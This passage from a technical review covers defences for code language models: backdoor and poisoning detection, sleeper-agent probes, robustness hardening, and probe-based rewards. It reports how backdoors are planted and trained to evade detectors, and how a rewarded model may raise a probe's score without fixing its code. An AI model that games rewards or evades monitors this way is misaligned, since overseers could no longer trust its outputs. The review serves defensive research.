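where *v* has length one. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains the model on the rest.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Eight clean examples have the states (0, 1) and (0, −1), four of each, and two poisoned examples have (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the states vary most in the first number. If each example's score is its squared difference from the average in that number, clean examples score 1 and poisoned ones score 16. Removing the three highest-scoring examples therefore removes both poisoned examples and one clean one.

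The method can fail when poisoned examples are rarer. If only one example in 100 has the state (5, 0), it adds little to the variation, so the states vary most in the second number. The poisoned example then scores 0, lower than every clean one. Adding the squared scores along the two main directions solves this problem, because the poisoned example then scores about 24.5 and the clean ones about 1.

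### Tuning the method for code

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether the settings that code researchers usually copy from earlier work are good. They poisoned 1, 5 or 10% of a set of Python functions and gave each poisoned function the same false summary, saying that it loads safely. They used three kinds of trigger: one identical in every example, one that varied at random and one adapted to each program. Without a defence, all nine attacks on CodeBERT, a small code model, succeeded every time.

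The researchers then tried 28 settings against each attack. Each time, they removed the suspected examples, retrained the model and measured the attack again. The 252 combinations took 1,260 hours on data-centre graphics processors. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

| Trigger | Share poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Identical | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
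| Identical | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Random | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine cases, and that the best settings lowered the success rate in those six by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Their table, however, shows a lower success rate in only five cases. Across all nine, the average reduction is about 28 points.

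The number of directions mattered most when poisoning was rare. With 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions and 97.8% with one to three, which fits the example above. The researchers recommend fewer directions against heavier poisoning, but the evidence is weak. With 5% poisoning, the averages were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, and the margins of error overlap widely. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78.4% to 67.3%. The best model to take hidden states from depended on the trigger.

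A defender can't choose the best settings in hindsight, and the share of poisoned examples caught is a poor guide to them, since its correlation with the actual protection was only 0.31. The share of clean examples in the remaining data had a correlation of 0.76, but calculating either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Even nearly clean data can be unsafe. After one clean-up of the data with 5% poisoning, only 0.17% of the remaining examples had the identical trigger, yet that attack still succeeded 28% of the time. The adapted trigger was in 0.33% of the remaining examples but never worked.

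Heavy poisoning leaves one visible sign, a higher test score. The score rises when a team's test data comes from the same poisoned source, because the model reproduces the false summaries. With 10% poisoning, it rose from 17.7 to about 26, but at 1% the change was too small to be a useful warning. A model that does far better on a team's own test set than in published results may therefore have been poisoned.

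Le and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, with 1% poisoning. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the success rate for the adapted trigger (from 25% to 12.5%) and the random one (from 100% to 50%), but the identical trigger still worked every time. All these rates are multiples of one-eighth, so the test may have included as few as eight triggered programs.

Adding a correctness score as another outlier test would not have helped detect the poisoning here, because the poisoned functions still worked and only their summaries were false.

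### Triggers that look like ordinary code

Many triggers are additions to a program, such as an odd name or a statement that never runs. Standardising names removes the odd name, and static analysis finds the unused statement without running the code. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used triggers that replace a common way of writing something with a rarer one that does the same, so there is nothing extra to remove.

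The attacks covered five tasks and six languages, and often succeeded more than 90% of the time while lowering ordinary performance by less than 1%. On average, automatic defences detected them 25.13% less often than inserted triggers, and human experts also found them harder to recognise. Clean code already contains many styles, so it is hard for a detector to tell a trigger from a programmer's habit.

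Rewriting all the code in one style would remove style-based triggers, but Ye and colleagues consider this impractical. When a language model standardised the code, it disrupted over 97% of inserted triggers on average, compared with 63.45% of style-based ones. Standardising code before computing a correctness score could help against misleading names, but it would therefore leave many style-based triggers in place.

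Some backdoors arise without an attacker, when a model learns an accidental link in clean training data. For example, if most functions that use a certain variable name happen to be free of defects, the model may treat the name as a sign that code is sound. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for these natural backdoors in 44 scenarios, with models ranging from CodeBERT to GPT-3.5, and found them in both small and large models.

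To find natural triggers, the researchers used trigger inversion, which searches for a piece of text that changes a model's answers on many clean programs to the same wrong label. Natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but programs that contained them were harder to separate from clean programs by their hidden states. Spectral methods also have no poisoned examples to remove, because natural triggers arise without poisoning. The researchers traced these triggers partly to biased training data and found that the details of the training procedure made little difference.

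Natural backdoors often carried over between models with the same training data or the same architecture, and from a model to an imitation trained on its answers. An attacker could therefore look for a closed model's backdoors in a substitute model. Of the defences tested, only unlearning worked consistently. It retrains a model to ignore triggers the defender has already found.

A correctness probe could have the same problem if one name appears mostly in the correct programs of its contrast pairs. This is an inference, but a team could check it by running trigger inversion on the probe.

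### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A team that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can still search the model for a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on a benchmark of about 800 poisoned general-purpose models. They inserted about 24,000 candidate words into test prompts one at a time, and counted how often each caused the unwanted behaviour.

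The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This is an optimistic test, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. In one model, 97% of random candidates also produced the wrong answer, so the planted trigger's first place meant little. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, but they found other text that made the model misbehave.

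Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for backdoor triggers without needing a list. It tries to extract memorised training examples and searches them for repeated text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the harmful output was insecure code, which varies from task to task, and found a working trigger in most of the six models.

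### Consensus decoding for hardware code

Yang and colleagues propose a defence for Verilog that needs only the model's token probabilities and control over how the next token is chosen, not the training data or hidden states. They assume that attackers hide triggers in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit does, such as remarks about style or quality. A trigger in the functional requirements would be riskier for the attacker, because changing those requirements can make the circuit fail its tests.

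A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, "Design an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" becomes "4-bit shift register with async reset". The main model then calculates the probabilities for each next token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. The method uses the probabilities from the full request when the two sets are similar, and gives more weight to the reduced request when they differ strongly.

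Suppose a token starting the planted code has a probability of 0.9 with the full request and 0.01 with the reduced one. The functional requirements can't explain the difference, so the method suppresses the token. Using only the reduced request would be simpler, but harmless descriptions often help the model write better code.

In tests of three attacks on three models with about 7 billion parameters, the attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and to 1.39% on another. Code quality stayed about the same or improved. Three other defences did at least 10 percentage points worse.

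All three attacks put their triggers where the method assumes they will be, so the results are little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who places one in the functional requirements. The method may also do more harm in ordinary software, where listing common security mistakes in the prompt can make code safer. It treats a request for security as non-functional, because the tests for a circuit don't check it, so its filter might weaken those instructions. Nobody appears to have tested this.

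### Whether the correctness signal falls when a backdoor fires

A correctness score computed from a model's hidden states could also help detect backdoors. If a trigger makes the model write faulty code but its hidden states still reflect the fault, the score should fall and a screen could catch the code. But poisoning might also change the hidden states so that the faulty code resembles correct code, in which case the score would stay high and the screen would miss it. No published experiment appears to have tested either possibility on a poisoned code model.

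The deciding experiment needs three versions of an open code model: the original, a copy fine-tuned on clean examples and a copy fine-tuned on the same examples plus some poisoned ones. The planted fault should be harmless and make the code fail its tests. Researchers would build a correctness direction in each version from pairs without the trigger. They would then have each version read the same correct and faulty programs, with and without the trigger in the prompt, and calculate

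gap = mean score of correct programs − mean score of faulty programs.

The table shows what each possibility predicts.

| Effect of the poisoning | Gap in the clean copy | Gap in the poisoned copy, no trigger | Gap in the poisoned copy, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes only the output | Large | Large | Large |
| The trigger makes the fault look correct | Large | Large | Small or negative |
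| The fault looks correct in general | Large | Small or negative | Small or negative |
| Unclear, as the signal never covered this fault | Small | Small | Small |

The last row matters because many planted flaws, such as the hidden register in the Verilog study, pass every test. For such flaws, researchers would have to run the experiment with a security direction.

The correct programs with the trigger are an essential control, because a trigger might lower the scores of all programs, and the researchers could mistake that drop for detection of the fault. The researchers should also have the poisoned copy write its own programs, because a model's hidden states may differ between writing a fault and reading one.

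The result could depend on which hidden states the experiment uses. Campos and colleagues use the one at the last token of the judging prompt, from which the model generates its verdict. If the backdoor changes the verdict, this state is likely to change too, so the experiment should also use states from the program's own tokens and from earlier layers. Separate probes for the program's correctness and the verdict's correctness, like those in the same study, would show whether a backdoored judge's hidden states still encode the program's correctness when its verdict is wrong.

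### Evidence from related experiments

The closest test supports the more hopeful answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt. The 12 sets of questions covered subjects such as arithmetic and geography. They trained probes only on prompts where the models answered truthfully, then applied them to prompts with the keyword.

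In the middle layers, the probes usually indicated the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. On questions harder than those used for training, the best kind of probe reached an AUC of 0.79. A probe that followed the wrong answers would have reached 0.53, and one trained on the truth in ordinary prompts reached 0.87. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead. A signal from the last layer, such as OPENIA's, may therefore be more vulnerable to a backdoor than one from the middle layers.

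Fine-tuning trained these models to give wrong answers to prompts with the keyword and right answers to prompts without it, which favored retaining both. A poisoned code model may lack this advantage. These models' answers were also single words, while a program can be wrong in many ways.

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested backdoored models that write code. One wrote vulnerable code when the prompt suggested real use and secure code when it suggested training. The researchers built a direction from two texts, a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the assistant was a helpful AI. Measured at the end of the prompt, this direction separated requests that would trigger the backdoor from other requests with an AUC of 0.993. The same method found no such difference in the model without the backdoor.

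This shows that a backdoor can be very visible in hidden states. But the direction can't have measured the code's quality, because the model had not yet written any code. The trigger also changed the hidden states so much that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A correctness score could therefore change when the trigger appears just because almost everything else does, and it could as easily rise as fall. Anthropic also warns that its way of inserting the backdoor may have made it unusually visible.

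Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the opposite answer in *Believe It or Not*, using false facts instead of code. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents per false fact, without any trigger. Probes trained on general knowledge then usually classified the false statements as true and the true facts they replaced as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

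The researchers also trained probes specifically to tell planted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. The probes caught most falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. By analogy, poisoning may make an unsafe default look correct more easily than it makes a function that always returns the same value look correct. But 40,000 documents about one claim is far more than most poisoning attacks use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the effect of such training on hidden states.

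Two other findings make it less certain that the score would fall. *ConfGuard* (2025) found that backdoored models produce their planted output with unusually high and steady confidence, so a correctness signal that partly measures confidence could rise. Hughes and colleagues found that the direction associated with a backdoor often differs from the direction for the behaviour the backdoor causes. A backdoor that produces faulty code might therefore leave the correctness direction almost unchanged.

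This evidence suggests that a signal from the middle layers would often survive a backdoor that appears only with a trigger, but would be less likely to survive training that presents a plausible fault as normal throughout. Both predictions are inferences from other tasks.

### Why a separate clean model is safer

A team that extracts a signal from a poisoned model may not notice the poisoning. In the earlier example with the direction (1, 0), correct programs scored 3 and 2, and one incorrect program had the state (1, 1) and scored 1. Suppose a trigger adds (2, 0) to the incorrect program's hidden state. The program then scores 3, as high as the best correct program. The team's contrast pairs don't contain the trigger, so the direction still passes every check.

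If some pairs contain the trigger, the direction itself can change. A trigger that appears mostly in the programs labelled correct would become part of the mean difference, like the incidental differences that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, and would raise the scores of other programs that contain it.

A separate clean model avoids the first problem, because the poisoned training has not changed its hidden states. It can review the finished code without the request that triggered the backdoor, much as Wiryadi used open models to review code from other sources. If a program scores high with the writing model but unusually low with the reviewer, the team has reason to inspect it more closely. Nobody has tested this comparison on a poisoned model.

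Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender usually can't count on having a clean model, and two models trained on the same public code could share a backdoor, whether planted or natural. Using a reviewer model from another developer, trained on different data, reduces that risk. So does using a model released before the suspect data appeared, although it may be a weaker judge. Wiryadi's probes were only modestly accurate, so even a clean reviewer would probably miss many planted flaws.

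## Hardening a model by training and testing it against an informed attacker

A separate reviewer model may catch some of a code model's mistakes, but it doesn't stop the code model from making them. A team with access to the code model's weights can also harden it, so that an altered prompt is less likely to make it write faulty code. The team can fine-tune the model on altered inputs, or edit the layer where an altered prompt does the most damage. Either change can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and an attacker who learns about the change can switch to a different alteration.

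### Prompts that undo known changes

Early defences added instructions to the prompt without changing the model. In *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose a one-word summary for Python functions. They then added unused code and print statements or renamed variables, choosing changes that misled a much smaller model. These changes made 21.0% of GPT-4's correct answers wrong. When they listed these kinds of change in the prompt and instructed GPT-4 to undo them first, the rate fell to 3.9%. With this prompt, GPT-4 also kept about 95% of its correct answers on unaltered functions.

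The same prompt failed against a new attack, in which a language model wrote misleading print statements. With five in each function, the attack succeeded 21.9% of the time without the defence and 22.2% with it, although the prompt asked GPT-4 to remove added print statements. Showing GPT-4 examples of altered functions lowered the success rate to 8.8%, but this had been the weaker defence against the original attack (14.6%), so a team that tested only that attack would have chosen the prompt that failed against the new one.

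### Fine-tuning on altered prompts

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can change a model's weights so that it resists attacks. Their attacker has black-box access and a limited number of attempts, and wants the model to write code that is insecure, wrong or doesn't match the prompt.

The training data consisted of 30,087 programming instructions with solutions. The researchers altered the instructions in nine ways, including typos, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back. They built 32 altered training sets that differed in size, kind of change, and share of altered examples, and kept one set unaltered. They then fine-tuned six models on each of the 33 sets, producing 198 versions. The six models had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and two of them were the same CodeLlama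 model at different numerical precisions.

The researchers measured robustness as

relative drop = (share solved with original prompts − share solved with altered prompts) / share solved with original prompts.

The table shows averages over the six models on HumanEval.

| Version | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
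| Fine-tuned on altered data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning itself. Altering the fine-tuning data raised the score on altered prompts by only half a percentage point and lowered it on original prompts by one point. Without fine-tuning, CodeLlama's score fell from 28.7% on original prompts to 3.2% on altered ones, a surprisingly large drop for changes in wording. The base models may have had trouble with the format of the altered prompts, which any fine-tuning might fix, but the researchers did not test this.

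The relative drop can also improve when a model gets worse. StarCoderBase-1B solved 17.7% of tasks with altered prompts after training on altered data, compared with 17.9% after training on unaltered data. Its relative drop still improved from 16.0% to 12.4%, because it solved fewer tasks with original prompts too. A team should therefore report the scores for both original and altered prompts, not just the relative drop.

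CodeLlama benefited most from the altered data. At full precision, its score on altered prompts rose from 25.4% to 29.3%, while its score on original prompts fell from 35.4% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model in the study, did worse on both. Mixtures with 50 to 70% altered examples gave the best balance. Doubling the amount of data made four of the six models more robust, but tripling it brought little further benefit.

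Training on one kind of change could weaken the model against others. Compared with training on unaltered data, training StarCoderBase-1B only on character-level changes raised its score on such changes from 14.3% to 15.6%, but lowered its score on word-level changes from 18.4% to 15.2% and on sentence-level changes from 18.9% to 16.6%. Training on all kinds together gave scores of 16.6%, 18.5% and 19.2%, respectively, so a broad mixture is safer.

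These results show some resistance to fixed alterations of familiar kinds, but not how the models would fare against the attacker in the study's own threat model, who could try several prompts and keep the most harmful one. The researchers altered only task descriptions and did not measure the effect on security.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) describes a way to train a model to keep its vectors for a program similar when the program's variable names, loops or branch order change. This training might make a correctness score harder to manipulate with such edits, but that has not been tested.

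### Editing one layer with CREME

CREME, the model-editing method in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), needs only one original prompt and one altered version of it, and changes a single weight matrix. In one of the paper's examples, CodeLlama had to calculate 2 to the power of *n*, modulo *p*. It solved the task with the original prompt, but when typos turned "modulo" into "mmodulo" and "numerics" into "numerixs", it multiplied *n* by 2 instead.

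To find the layer to edit, CREME runs the altered prompt once for each layer, replacing that layer's hidden states with those from the original prompt. It tests the resulting code and calculates

recovery = (pass rate after replacement − pass rate with altered prompt) / (pass rate with original prompt − pass rate with altered prompt).

If the pass rate is 80% with the original prompt, 20% with the altered one and 65% after the replacement, the recovery is 0.75. CREME selects the layer with the highest recovery. It then adjusts the output matrix of that layer's small network to reduce

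loss = *D*(altered, original) + 0.1 × *D*(original after edit, original before edit),

where *D* is the mean squared distance between the hidden states for two prompts. The distance between the altered and original prompts falls as the model learns to process them alike. The other distance limits how much the edit changes the model's response to the original prompt. The edit takes at most 20 steps and needs no example of correct code.

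The main test covered two models with 7 billion parameters, two benchmarks and two kinds of prompt alteration. Averaged over these eight settings, the models passed 68.7% of the time with original prompts and 23.4% with altered ones. CREME raised the pass rate on altered prompts to 37.3%, compared with 33.9% for a method that trains small added matrices. The reported relative improvement is 63%, but CREME recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. Performance on unaltered prompts stayed within 1% of its original level.

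The test included only prompts where the alteration had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points, so the average benefit over all prompts would be smaller. The researchers also tested each edit only on other prompts with the same kind of alteration. The average recovery across 20 kinds of alteration was about 30%, but it was only 16% for rephrased sentences. An attacker can use either typos or rephrasing, and it is unknown whether an edit made for typos helps against rephrasing.

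Fine-tuning and CREME both change hidden states, so a correctness direction from the original model may not work on the hardened one. The team should rebuild the direction and repeat the checks on it.

### Using the signal to choose training examples

A team could also use the correctness signal to choose training data, by fine-tuning the model on the programs that score highest. This use is an inference from the ranking that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested. The benefit would probably be small, because that ranking seldom did much better than a random choice, so many of the training examples would still be faulty. Where tests exist, running them is a better way to choose the programs.

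Choosing tasks may be a better use of the signal, because it separates tasks more reliably than it separates attempts at the same task. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a related method for training a model to write practice tasks. A probe on a second, frozen model estimates how useful each task will be, and a separate check penalises invalid tasks. Di Cicco's probe could similarly help a team find tasks that the team's model solves only sometimes.

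### Why a rewarded model may raise its score without improving its code

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a reward and becomes more likely to write similar answers if the reward was high. For code, the reward usually depends on tests. A correctness score would take fewer resources and would work for tasks without tests, but training would then favour whatever raises the score, even if the code is wrong.

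In the earlier example where length influenced the direction, one extra unit of length raised a program's score by about 0.45. Repairing the fault, which changed the first number by 2, would raise the score by about 1.8. Adding four units of harmless length would earn the same reward and is probably easier to learn than repairing faults.

If the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the model can also raise the probe's score by changing those states without changing its code. Having a frozen copy of the model read the code, and probing that copy's states instead, prevents this, but padding and style can still raise the score. The correctness signals described earlier were also weakest when comparing attempts at the same task, which is a problem for training methods that rely on such comparisons.

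Steering experiments also show that a higher score does not necessarily mean better code. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly filling in partly hidden text. Probes could distinguish passing from failing programs in six such models. Moving the hidden states along a probe's direction did not reliably improve the code, but moving them the opposite way made it worse.

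Reinforcement learning can make this gap grow unnoticed. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model earned separate rewards for correct answers and for desirable behaviour. By step 1,302, its total reward was still rising while its accuracy was falling, and the drop in accuracy showed up only on questions outside the training data. The paper proposes rewarding the behaviour only when the answer is correct. A team could likewise count a correctness score only for programs that pass their tests, but would then lose the advantage of not needing tests.

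The best evidence for such rewards comes from factual claims, not code. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false statements. Probes on a frozen copy of the model supplied most of the reward, and the copy was also used to grade whether each correction was readable and on topic. The complete system, which also used the probes at inference to find errors and choose the best of 32 corrections, made 58% fewer false claims. The trained model alone made 10% fewer.

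The researchers checked the final results using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search rather than the probes themselves. However, the same tool had labelled the data for the probes, so mistakes shared by both could have gone unnoticed. The researchers found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, but they consider it plausible that it would with longer training. Running the probes over the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the reward.

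For code, the independent check should be a set of tests that the team never uses for rewards, for choosing the probe or for deciding when to stop training. Otherwise, the model or the team's choices could adapt to the tests, and passing them would no longer be independent evidence. Tests miss some faults too, so the team also needs security tests and some human review.

Higher test scores don't prove that the model learned anything from the correctness signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that even random rewards can bring out coding abilities that a model already has. The team should therefore train another copy with random rewards and compare the two.

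The team could also search for faulty programs that score well and add them to its contrast pairs. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a similar method, Adv-RM, which trains a model to find poor answers that a reward model rates highly, then retrains the reward model on them. Nobody appears to have tried this with a correctness probe. Using a probe as a reward makes it less trustworthy as a screen, because training has pushed the code model toward code that the probe scores highly.

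### How to judge a defence

An evaluation should first specify what the attacker can access. An attacker who can submit code only once is much weaker than one who sees a score after every attempt, and an attacker with a copy of the probe can search offline for faulty code that it scores highly. A claim of robustness means little unless the team states which of these attackers it tested against and how many attempts it allowed.

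The attacker should also know the defence, because otherwise the test may show only that old attacks fail against it. For a correctness screen, the strongest version of the editing experiment proposed earlier would give the attacker the model, the direction and the threshold.

The team must also report any loss of functionality in the generated code, as well as false alarms, since a screen that flags everything misses no attacks. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tests three defences on Python tasks with both functional and security tests. SVEN is the trained prefix described earlier, SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure code, and PromSec rewrites the prompt until it reaches a limit or a scanner finds no weaknesses in the code.

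| Defence | Secure according to CodeQL | Failed to run correctly | Passed functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

The researchers reversed security advice in the prompts, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". CodeQL then rated 99.4% of PromSec's programs as secure, slightly more than without the attack, but only 3.1% passed the tests.

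Tessa and colleagues conclude that the defences damage functionality, but their comparison doesn't include the same models without a defence. Some of these models were already weak. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen solved only 14.0% of HumanEval tasks without SVEN and 11.7% with it. Much of the failure in the table may therefore come from the models rather than the defences.

Finally, the team should hold back some kinds of attack during development, including when it chooses settings and thresholds. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on attacks strengthens a model against the types used in training, but often reduces its accuracy somewhat. A test on familiar attacks can miss failures like that of GPT-4's defensive prompt against new print statements.

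### Detectors tested on prepared attackers

Attackers who prepare for a detector based on hidden states can defeat it, as Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their own detector, which doesn't use hidden states, tests whether the model produces an output in the same way as it does on a small set of trusted examples.

The method makes many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's original answer to the new prompt. The loss is high when the model assigns an output a low probability. The score is the average correlation between the new prompt's losses and those of each trusted example. Suppose three changes to the weights move a trusted example's loss by 1, −1 and 0. If they move the new prompt's loss by 2, −2 and 0, the correlation is 1, which suggests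 that both depend on the same parts of the model. If they move it by 1, 1 and −2, the correlation is 0. A low average is a warning that the new answer may depend on different parts of the model than the trusted examples do.

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B that made it answer with a fixed hostile phrase. The table compares their method's AUC with that of the best of four detectors based on hidden states.

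| Backdoor | Best hidden-state detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text as trigger, after full training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger is a user who is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade hidden-state detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The attacker in the last row had prepared for other detectors, so the result doesn't show whether functional attribution would withstand an attacker who targets it. A fixed phrase is probably also easier to detect than faulty code. The method needs far more computing than reading hidden states, and the researchers suggest using it to check cases flagged by a monitor that needs less computing. A team could set the threshold so that 5% of the trusted examples raise a false alarm.

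*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests its detection method against an attacker who knows the method. The defender takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. The defender then compares the two models on other prompts and inspects the ones on which they differ most.

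The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on each suspect model. One model had a backdoor triggered by users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, so a defender could have found the trigger's subject without knowing the trigger itself. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant groups well above chance.

The informed attacker then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to look normal under this method, using six settings. The backdoor worked on 13 to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, down from 100%, and the Harry Potter group ranked between 9th and 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

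In one setting, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so a defender who inspected only the top ten would have missed it. A backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker. The test covered only one backdoor and one general way of evading the method, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. Neither this study nor the one on functional attribution tested a correctness signal.

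### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists the minimum evidence that a team should have before making each claim about its own defence.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Hardening makes the model more robust | Scores on original and altered prompts for the unmodified model, a copy fine-tuned on unaltered data and the hardened model, including a kind of alteration absent from development |
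| Hardening does not harm ordinary work | Functional and security tests on the same unaltered tasks, before and after hardening |
| Training on the correctness signal improves code | Better results than a copy trained with random rewards, on tests that played no part in training or model selection |
| The screen catches faulty code | Detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance, on new projects and on small inserted faults |
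| The screen withstands an informed attacker | The same rates when the attacker knows the model, probe and threshold and tries several strategies, with tests confirming that the code is still faulty |
| The detector finds backdoors in code models | Results for several backdoors that produce faulty code, with clean models as controls and attackers who target this detector, including how often each backdoor still works |
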